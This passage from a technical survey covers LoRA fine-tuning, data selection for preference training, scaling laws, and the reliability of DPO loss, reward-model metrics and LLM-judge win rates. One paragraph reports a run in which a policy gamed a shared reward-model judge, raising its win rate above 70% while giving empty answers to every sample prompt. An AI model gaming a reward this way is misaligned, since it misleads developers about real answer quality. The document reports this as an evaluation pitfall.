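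Research on SFT shows a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) retested several selection methods that had done well on pools of 10,000 to 300,000 examples. Almost none clearly beat random selection on two larger pools, one with a million examples and one with 440,000 conversations. The larger pools also drew on more varied sources, so size may not be the only reason.

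In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five measures of difficulty on three question-answering datasets and found that random selection often matched or beat them. To see why, they grouped the training examples into clusters of similar content and compared each cluster's share of the selected subset with its share of the whole dataset. The more these shares differed, the lower the accuracy after training tended to be, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Choosing the hardest examples leaves out parts of the task that a random sample would cover in roughly the same proportions as the full dataset.

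One selection method divides the data into as many clusters as the number of examples wanted and takes one example from each. It did about as well as random selection on the three datasets, but on Tülu 3's varied mixture of SFT data it beat every other method when the subset was small. A developer whose data covers many kinds of request could use the same method on preference pairs, though the experiments did not include any.

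### Why the results disagree

The most important difference between these methods is whether they select pairs before or after labelling. Deng and colleagues, Qi and colleagues and the influence study all score pairs that are already labelled, so they can remove pairs with wrong labels. Active preference learning can't do this because it chooses pairs before the judge has labelled them.

Preference datasets contain plenty of noise. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that a separate reward model's rankings matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of five popular datasets, including UltraFeedback, though some of the mismatches will be the reward model's mistakes. In the influence study, a simple reward-model filter gave about 70% of the full method's gain over random selection on AlpacaEval for the two 8-billion-parameter models, and a third to just under 60% for the smaller ones. A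 new selection method should therefore have to beat such a filter as well as random selection.

Coverage matters here too. *When Data is the Algorithm* combined five datasets and at first kept only pairs that had a good prompt, a high-scoring preferred answer and a label that agreed with the reward model. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of the filtered data, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. Models trained on the filtered data did worse on code and instruction-following than models trained on TuluDPO. Adding 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, fixed this. The final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0. UltraMix draws on a larger pool than TuluDPO, so this comparison does not show that the filters beat a random draw from that pool.

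Scoring can also take more computation than it saves. On one dataset, Qi and colleagues needed 83 minutes to score all the pairs and train on a tenth of them, and 126 minutes to train on everything. Training on a tenth should take about 13 minutes, so scoring took most of the 83 minutes. In that time, a developer could have trained on about two thirds of the pairs, chosen at random. The practical version of the influence method first trains for one epoch on all the training data, so it saves no computation over a full run of ordinary length. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, active selection made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

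The scores that depend on labels don't reduce the cost of labelling. A developer who keeps the best 6,000 of 60,000 pairs still has to pay for all 60,000 labels, unless the dataset is public. A developer with only a few thousand pairs would do better to remove just those whose labels look wrong.

Finally, the judge may favour the same kinds of answers as the selection method. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also judged Deng and colleagues' results. Keeping the pairs that most clearly reflect GPT-4's preferences could raise its scores for the trained model's answers more than users' ratings. The closest evidence is a run in which Oh and colleagues used one reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. The policy's win rate rose above 70%, yet it ended up giving empty answers to all 16 sample prompts. That run shows how misleading a shared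 judge can be, but it does not measure the effect of selection. To measure that effect, a developer could have people compare a few hundred answers from models trained on selected and random pairs.

### No scaling law for selected pairs

No one seems to have fitted a curve yet to performance against the number of selected preference pairs. Deng and colleagues plot results for several subset sizes, and Qi and colleagues report the accuracy of reward models trained on different shares of SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human comparisons, but neither paper fits a formula. In Deng and colleagues' results, with a β of 0.01, 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as the full set of 60,000.

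An ordinary scaling law would fail on the SHP results because larger subsets include pairs with worse scores, so the quality of the data changes along with the amount. Selection has no effect once the subset includes every pair. Accuracy was 62.8% with the top 5% of pairs, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15%, 69.8% with 30% and 70.1% with all of them. If every doubling had added as much as the first, accuracy with the full set would have been 96%.

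A scaling law for data selection would therefore need at least two variables, the number of pairs kept and the size of the pool, because the best 6,000 pairs out of 600,000 should differ from the best 6,000 out of 60,000. A developer could partly avoid this problem by keeping a fixed share of the pool instead of a fixed number of pairs. For example, they could draw random pools of 6,000, 12,000 and 24,000 pairs, keep the best half of each by the same score, and train on those halves. The quality of the selected pairs would then stay roughly constant as the trial grows, and the results might follow a smooth curve. Running the same trials on random halves would show whether the advantage of selection grows or shrinks with pool size.

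## Fine-tuning with LoRA when memory is limited

Training on fewer examples shortens a run but doesn't reduce the memory it takes, because the model stays the same size. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb for full fine-tuning of about 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 GB, while a high-end consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can reduce memory use enough to fine-tune such a model on one card, because it freezes the weights and trains only a small correction to them.

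### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W' = W + (α/r) × BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64. The developer chooses the constant α. Training changes only A and B. A 4096 × 4096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B contain 16 × 4096 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the number in the full matrix.

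The rank limits which corrections are possible. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B is (1, 2) and A is (3, 0, −1), their product has the rows (3, 0, −1) and (6, 0, −2), so every row is a multiple of A. A rank-16 correction is a sum of 16 such products. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA*, hypothesising that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change. For GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

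Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model is initially the same as the original. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix.

Dividing by r makes early training nearly independent of the rank. Each of the r patterns in BA has the same expected first update, and the division turns their sum into an average. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports early learning curves so similar across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank.

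After training, a developer can add the correction to W once, and the model then runs as fast as before. Keeping the correction separate instead saves storage. A rank-4 adapter that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the model. One copy of the model with a hundred such adapters would therefore need 354 GB, while a hundred fully tuned copies would need 35 TB.

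Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Later results favour adapting every layer, especially the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the parameters. When Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, adapting only the feed-forward matrices at rank 128 worked better than adapting only the attention matrices at rank 256, although both adapters had about 250 million parameters.

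### Where the memory goes

Of the 16 bytes per parameter in full fine-tuning, two usually hold the weight, two hold its gradient and twelve are for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. LoRA needs gradients and optimiser data only for the adapter matrices A and B. At rank 16 on all layers, Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million adapter parameters, which take 0.7 GB on top of the 16 GB for the frozen model. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

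*QLoRA* (2023) describes how to shrink the frozen weights too, by storing each in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 values, which QLoRA spaces so that each would represent an equal share of normally distributed weights. The values are therefore closest together near zero, where most weights lie. QLoRA also compresses the scaling constants that this format needs and prevents brief spikes in memory use from stopping the run. Li and colleagues mention a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a single 48 GB GPU, where the 4-bit weights take up about 33 GB.

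LoRA saves more memory in RLHF and DPO than in SFT, because those two methods also need a reference model. With LoRA, the program can switch the adapter off to turn the policy back into its reference model, so it doesn't have to keep a second copy in memory. The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this saving as the reason for using LoRA in DPO, especially with larger models. The frozen weights must be those of the SFT model, so a developer who also used LoRA for SFT should merge that adapter into the weights first.

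These estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model follow from the figures above. They assume that QLoRA stores the reward model in 4 bits as well.

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 128 GB | 17 GB | 5 GB |
| DPO with the reference model in memory | 144 GB | 17 GB | 5 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model of the same size | 160 GB | 33 GB | 9 GB |

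Offline DPO can also avoid the second model by using stored reference probabilities. The shared base is more useful in RLHF, where stored probabilities aren't enough because the policy keeps generating new answers.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps in order to compute gradients. LoRA still needs them, because the gradients for the adapters in the early layers must pass back through the frozen model. Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder Up, Memory Down*, point out that activations often take up the most memory. Recomputing them when needed saves memory but takes time. Zheng and colleagues instead train a small side network that takes the frozen model's intermediate results as input, so no gradient passes through the large model. This roughly halves peak memory, which is enough to fit a 7-billion-parameter model on a 12 GB card with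 texts of 2,000 tokens. The method's accuracy on MATH-500 was 68.9%, against 70.4% for QLoRA, a difference that may be due to chance.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. For each token, full fine-tuning of an N × N matrix takes about 3N² multiplications: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr multiplications for its own small matrices. At N = 4096 and r = 16, the total is 67% of that for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3 trained about a third faster with LoRA.

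### A scaling law for rank, data and model size

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, looked for a law that covers both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They pre-trained bilingual models of 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on translation and multilingual summarisation. The law they chose is

L = A/(X^α × D^β) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is one other quantity, such as model size, the amount of pre-training data or the number of adapter parameters. (This α is an exponent and has nothing to do with LoRA's α.) For a fixed X, the formula reduces to the older power law. A version that adds separate terms for X and D fitted about as well but was slightly worse at predicting held-out results.

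Increasing the rank helped very little. Zhang and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 128 on the 1-billion-parameter model, and the exponent for adapter parameters was far below 0.01. Even with an exponent of 0.01, using 32 times as many adapter parameters would remove only 3.4% of the reducible loss. A higher rank sometimes increased the loss slightly.

They also found a larger β for full fine-tuning than for LoRA, so full fine-tuning gains more from extra data. They recommend LoRA for thousands of examples and full fine-tuning for millions, although the crossover point varied greatly between tasks. The comparison of exponents is uncertain because the LoRA runs used 8,000 to 100,000 examples and the full fine-tuning runs used 100,000 or more. Lin and colleagues showed that fine-tuning curves can start nearly flat, so LoRA's smaller β may partly reflect its smaller datasets.

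The law helps little in choosing between unrelated models. With the same A, β and E for every size, the curves of two models never cross, and the larger model is better at every D if α is positive. In Lin and colleagues' translation experiment, however, GPT-2 overtook the much larger OPT-6.7B. The law could describe this only with different constants for the two model families.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

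Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods more carefully by searching for the best learning rate separately at every rank from 1 to 512. The SFT experiments trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tülu 3's instructions and on OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same loss throughout training. Lower ranks followed the same loss curve at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. The researchers attribute this to the adapter running out of capacity. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, so small differences may not mean much. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to reproduce the experiments with its TRL library.

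LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when batches were large. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap was small with batches of 32 and grew with larger ones, and raising the rank didn't reduce it. Both methods had their lowest loss with small batches, so the gap matters mainly to developers who use large batches to save time.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models). A poorly chosen rate can make LoRA look weaker than it is. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts, with up to 15 runs per setting. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. For one of their two model types, they also chose both rates by the same search, and the gap closed.

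*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) attributes the factor of ten to values of α that are too small. If a training step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, the product BA changes by

BΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA

The terms BΔA and ΔB·A move the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, but ΔB·ΔA may point anywhere. Raising α scales all three terms equally, whereas doubling the learning rate doubles the first two and quadruples ΔB·ΔA. In the paper's experiments, at the usual learning rate for full fine-tuning, the best α was at least 256 and grew with the square root of the rank. Common values are 16 and 32. Thinking Machines Lab reports that it could not improve on α = 32, so the advice to raise α isn't settled.

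Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, removed the factor of ten another way. They initialise B with random numbers and A with zeros, and add BA without dividing by the rank. The best learning rate is then roughly the same at every rank and matches the best rate for full fine-tuning. They confirmed this on language, image and reinforcement-learning tasks. A developer can therefore find a learning rate with LoRA runs, which take less compute, and use it for full fine-tuning.

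### How much an adapter has to store

Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, with a policy-gradient method that, like GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the mean for its group. Even rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise. Results with Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, were similar.

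The researchers had expected this because they estimated that the training would supply much less information than even a small adapter can store. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If each answer's reward provides one bit (right or wrong), the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits in each.

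A policy-gradient update is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. That gradient depends on the policy and the sampled answer, but not on the reward function. All the update's information about the reward function therefore comes from the advantage, which carries only a few bits if it can take only a few values.

SFT supplies much more information. A typical loss is about one bit per token, so 10,000 examples of 500 tokens contain up to 5 million bits. This is an upper limit, because a model can learn to write good answers without memorising the examples. The amount of information in the data may explain why higher ranks helped so little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If a translated sentence has 30 tokens, their largest LoRA dataset contained about 3 million bits. Their rank-4 adapter had about 1.9 million parameters, so it could store about 3.8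 million bits.

Thinking Machines Lab did not test DPO. A preference label also carries at most one bit, but the DPO gradient depends on every token of both answers, so it is unclear which of the two estimates applies.

The argument also applies when the policy wrote both answers and someone then labelled them. The label determines only which answer the training step makes more likely and which less likely, so 60,000 pairs give at most 60,000 bits about what annotators want. At the start of training, swapping the label exactly reverses the gradient, so with random labels the first updates would cancel on average, however long the answers were.

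Fixed datasets often contain answers from other models, and then the text itself is informative. Suppose a much stronger model wrote every preferred answer and a weak model wrote every rejected one. The labels would contain almost no information, because the rule "prefer the strong model" predicts all of them. Yet each step would raise the log-probability of the strong model's answer, as SFT does, and pull the policy towards that answer's facts and wording. The policy can lower the DPO loss without storing most of these details, since the loss rewards only the right ranking. Offline DPO should therefore use between one bit of capacity per pair and one bit per token, and more when the answers differ more from what the policy would write.

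The argument shows that a small adapter has enough capacity to store the information in the rewards, but not that a low-rank update can express the right change to the model or that training will find that change.

### Reasoning with 13 parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which can train far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA. It combines the main directions of each frozen matrix in fixed random patterns and trains only the patterns' weights, which many matrices can share. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and with SFT, searching for the best learning rate at each number of trained parameters.

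| Trained parameters | Accuracy with GRPO (%) | Accuracy with SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can hold only 208 bits, so GRPO cannot have stored much more than a general change of behaviour. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Some of the gain may come from the answer format. In another of their tables, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters.

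Their results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. They tested only mathematical tasks, however, and other researchers suspect that Qwen models saw similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

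### High ranks that collapse

A larger adapter is not always safer. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the Qwen3-8B base model with GRPO on 5,399 hard mathematics problems.

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The collapse also depended on the batch size. Doubling it from 64 to 128 reduced accuracy at rank 64 from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a repeat with another random seed gave nearly the same figures. The larger batch meant fewer training steps, but rank 8 reached 64.0% with the same reduced number of steps. Sampling more answers per problem did not prevent the collapse at rank 256.

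Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for all ranks, and they acknowledge that tuning it for each rank might move the boundary. Chen and colleagues' SFT experiments suggest that a learning rate that is safe at rank 8 could be too high at rank 128. With the usual initialisation and division by r, the best learning rate hardly changed with rank, but a slightly higher rate made training diverge.

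High ranks can work in other forms of training. *SRPO* (2026) describes a method that gives the model feedback on every token instead of one reward per answer. With LoRA at rank 128, the method reached 97.8% of its full fine-tuning score on AIME'24, a difference of about half a problem in a 30-problem contest.

### LoRA with DPO

DPO also seems to work at low ranks. *LoRTA* (2024) reports rank-1 DPO on Llama2-7B, with 524,000 trained parameters. The loss on held-out pairs was 0.44, compared with 0.69 for an untrained policy, and larger ranks brought no improvement. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) also used rank-1 DPO, training 0.02% of a model's parameters. Neither result shows how full fine-tuning would have compared.

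In Hermes 3, DPO with rank-32 LoRA raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on five of six benchmarks, by at most 2.3 points. It made almost no difference to the larger models, so the developers released those without it. Their learning rate was 0.000003, only three times Rafailov and colleagues' default for full fine-tuning, so a higher rate might have improved the scores more.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, made the direct comparison on GPT-2. The task, with 283,011 training examples, was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. In DPO, the correct label was the preferred answer and the wrong label the rejected one.

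| Accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.9 | 87.7 |
| DPO after SFT | 90.1 | 88.5 |

Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA with both losses, and LoRA saved no time on the hardware used. The settings may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. In the comparison of ranks, its learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning, and the batches contained 128 examples. Rank 16 also did worse than rank 4, which suggests a training problem rather than a lack of capacity.

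The experiment provides little evidence about DPO, because with only two labels DPO is almost the same as SFT. If z is the log-odds the model gives the correct label, the SFT loss is −log σ(z). The paper's DPO loss, which leaves out the reference model, is −log σ(βz), so the two are identical when β is 1. The 89.5% that DPO reached without any SFT is therefore unsurprising.

Their other task was more like ordinary preference training, but it had very few pairs. GPT-2 had to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. In each pair, the preferred answer was the original continuation and the rejected answer was written by the model. The score measures overlap with the original text, and SFT alone scored between 41 and 42.

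| Preference pairs | Source of the prompts | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Sonnets already used for SFT | 0.19 |
| 65 | Sonnets not used for SFT | 0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65 sonnets, with five rejected answers each | 0 |

Neither gain is convincing, because the score of a single SFT model varied by about 0.3 from one random sample to another, and each gain comes from the best of up to eight epochs on only 12 held-out development poems. Adding more rejected answers for the same 65 prompts did not help.

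### Choosing models with LoRA trial runs

A developer who lacks the memory for full fine-tuning will usually use LoRA for the final run, so the trial runs can use it too. Zhang and colleagues found that LoRA's loss follows a predictable curve between 8,000 and 100,000 examples. Zheng and colleagues found the same for QLoRA on 100,000 to 500,000 mathematics problems, with a β of 0.26 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.27 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Both groups used the older power law. No one seems to have tested the rectified law, or the Accept then Stop algorithm, on LoRA runs with a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

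A low-rank adapter may follow the curve on 3,200 examples but lack the capacity to follow it on a million, and small trials can't reveal this. The trials and the full run should therefore use the same rank, chosen to suit the full dataset. The best learning rate may also depend on the length of the run, because B starts at zero and changes to A have little effect until B has grown. Thinking Machines Lab has preliminary evidence that runs of under about 100 steps do best with 15 times the learning rate for full fine-tuning, instead of ten times. With batches of 32, a trial on 3,200 examples has 100 steps, so using one learning rate for all dataset sizes could make the smallest runs look worse than they should and the curve too steep.

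Using LoRA trials to choose a model for full fine-tuning is more speculative. The best reason to expect it to work is that, with enough rank and a good learning rate, the two methods have almost the same loss on small datasets. But the forecast depends on the slope of the curve as well as its height. Suppose a developer fits a line to runs on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples and extends it to 1,638,400. If LoRA's loss is 1% too high in all three runs, the forecast is also 1% too high, but if it is 1% too high only in the largest run, the forecast is more than 5% too high.

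LoRA's disadvantage probably varies between models, so LoRA trials could rank candidates differently from full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods narrows as models grow, so LoRA trials would tend to favour large candidates. For example, a small model might reach a loss of 1.50 with full fine-tuning and 1.60 with LoRA, while a large one reaches 1.55 and 1.58. The LoRA trials would then pick the large model, although the small one does better with full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that trials with very small adapters would also favour Qwen over Llama.

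There is little direct evidence on whether models rank in the same order under LoRA as under full fine-tuning. In Huang and colleagues' medical test, Phi-3-small fell from first place to last when LoRA replaced full fine-tuning, though this may have been chance. Thinking Machines Lab trained 14 models with both methods on the same data, but used the results only to study learning rates. Kazakov and Javat compared three base models using two kinds of adapter and got the same order both times. However, one model scored about 80% and the others below 4%, and they fully fine-tuned only the best one.

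For now, a sensible compromise is to use LoRA trials to narrow a long list to three or four candidates, then repeat the trials for those few with full fine-tuning on a rented machine. Runs on a few thousand examples are short, so the rental should cost little.

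## Measuring small trial runs

To be useful, a trial run must produce a number that can be measured precisely at small scale and that reflects what the developer wants from the full run. Held-out loss meets both conditions for SFT, because a 200-token answer gives 200 predictions to average and the loss measures exactly what SFT trains. In preference training, the metrics that are easy to measure precisely are poor guides to answer quality, and the metrics that track quality are noisy or biased.

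### DPO loss

Let Δ be the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βΔ), so it depends only on the product βΔ. For example, the loss is 0.31 both with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100 and with β = 0.02 and Δ = 50.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) produced such cases in real runs by halving the learning rate when doubling β. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after six epochs.

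| Dataset | β | Learning rate | Held-out DPO loss | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.814 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.278 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.585 | 0.008 |

The losses are almost the same, but the KL divergences differ by a factor of three on UltraFeedback and ten on HelpSteer3. On UltraFeedback, the policy with the larger KL divergence also performed worse, with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the other policy.

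With plain gradient descent, each step changes Δ by an amount roughly proportional to learning rate × β × σ(−βΔ). Two runs with the same product of learning rate and β therefore slow down at about the same value of βΔ. This gives them about the same loss, but the run with the smaller β has a larger Δ. In a similar pair of runs on Anthropic's HH data, the losses differed by up to 0.03.

A developer also cannot infer from β how far the policy has moved from the reference model. With a fixed learning rate on HelpSteer3, the final KL divergence per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. A very small β shrinks the gradient so much that the policy hardly moves. Kruzhilov notes that AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, partly hides this effect.

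Subtracting log 2 from the loss and dividing by β makes the difference visible. The two UltraFeedback runs then score −17.2 and −8.6. But the policy with the lower score also has the lower win rate, so the rescaled loss measures how far training has gone rather than how well the policy performs.

Using the same β in every trial doesn't solve this either. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of β and learning rate. The combination with the lowest held-out loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, on a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst. For the smallest model, it was the worst combination. When only the learning rate varied and β stayed the same, the rank correlation between low loss and benchmark results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending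 on model size.

### Reward-model accuracy and score

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. In their comparison of four public preference datasets, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

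Suppose annotators prefer one answer 90% of the time. With 30% of the labels flipped, that answer is labelled as better 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF, the difference between the two answers' reward scores then falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. The ranking is still right, so accuracy doesn't change, but in PPO the same β now makes the KL penalty 3.3 times as strong relative to the reward. The reward model's loss on correctly labelled pairs rises from 0.33 to 0.48, so a developer should record this loss as well as accuracy.

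*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks test reward models on pairs of answers from many models, whereas RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers. If the two sets of answers differ a lot, benchmark accuracy can be misleading.

The reward model's average score for the policy's answers is even less suitable for a forecast. It keeps rising during over-optimisation, and if each trial trains its own reward model, the scores can't be compared on a single curve. A single extra reward model that no policy trains against can at least score every run on the same scale.

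### Reward-model benchmarks

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested whether a reward model's benchmark results predict the quality of the policy it trains. Nine reward models each scored the same 128,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained a copy of that model with DPO on each reward model's choices, and users of Chatbot Arena, a site for blind comparisons, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of the final ratings, reaching a correlation of 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the categories where a reward model did worst.

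With nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.3 and 0.96. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the starting model, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters). Each policy received about 2,000 votes, but its rating was still uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, and the best and worst policies were only 44 points apart.

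Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts results depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the average to about 60. The exceptions were reward models built on a different fine-tuned version of Llama from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but hardly improved the policy.

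A benchmark can therefore screen out bad reward models, but it can't rank the good ones by how well they will work with PPO. When trials are used to choose between models from different families, a single shared reward model may work best for candidates from its own family. The trials would then partly measure how closely each candidate is related to the reward model.

Later results are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two older benchmarks. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the researchers ranked only six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Accuracy alone only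 weakly predicted the trained policy's quality, but a score that also checked the reasons correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on HelpSteer3. This check can't be used on ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

### Win rates and biased judges

A win rate is closer to what users care about because it compares new answers that the policy writes. The opponent should be the same for every candidate. A win rate over each candidate's own SFT model measures how much that candidate improved, and a weak model can improve a lot and still be the worst choice.

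The judge is usually another language model, which may favour answers for reasons other than quality. Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie in *Judging the Judges*. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. An unbiased judge would score zero.

| Judge | Markdown formatting over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
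|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Each length score is based on 50 pairs, so the two negative scores may be due to chance. The judges' preference for formatting is too large to be chance, and it is stronger than people's. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

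People have some preference for longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in model judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve model judges chose the longer answer more often than human annotators did, across seven languages. Judges tended to favour answers from their own model family in nine of the twelve combinations tested. The best judge matched 68.8% of the human labels, but always giving the most common label would have matched 66.0%, because so many labels were ties. Majority votes among several judges did no better than the best single judge.

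A constant bias in the judge would do little harm to a forecast, but the effect of a bias toward long answers can grow, because preference training often makes answers longer as it proceeds. Suppose a model's answers are longer after 2,000 preference pairs than after 1,000, and longer again after 4,000, while their true quality stays the same. The measured win rate would still rise, and a developer who extrapolated it would be extrapolating the growth in length.

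More comparisons can't remove such a bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the log-odds that a judge picks answer a over answer b as

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

where θ is quality, x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the bias towards elaboration and κ is the bias towards the answer shown first. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtracting 0.5 from c leaves every prediction unchanged, so no number of verdicts can separate quality from bias. What does work is to show the judge a terse and an elaborated version of the same answer. Their quality then cancels, and the verdicts reveal c directly once the order has been balanced.

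Using a stronger judge also helps. Xu and colleagues estimated c at 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, which means it would choose the elaborated one of two equally good answers about 86% of the time. The estimates were 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, though the Claude estimate came from a single set of answers. Correcting for length afterwards is riskier. On LLMBar, a benchmark that includes attractive but wrong answers, a correction fitted to human labels raised one judge's accuracy on one subset from 58% to 86%. But on a set of summaries where people rated longer ones higher, a correction made without human labels worsened the selection of the best summaries.

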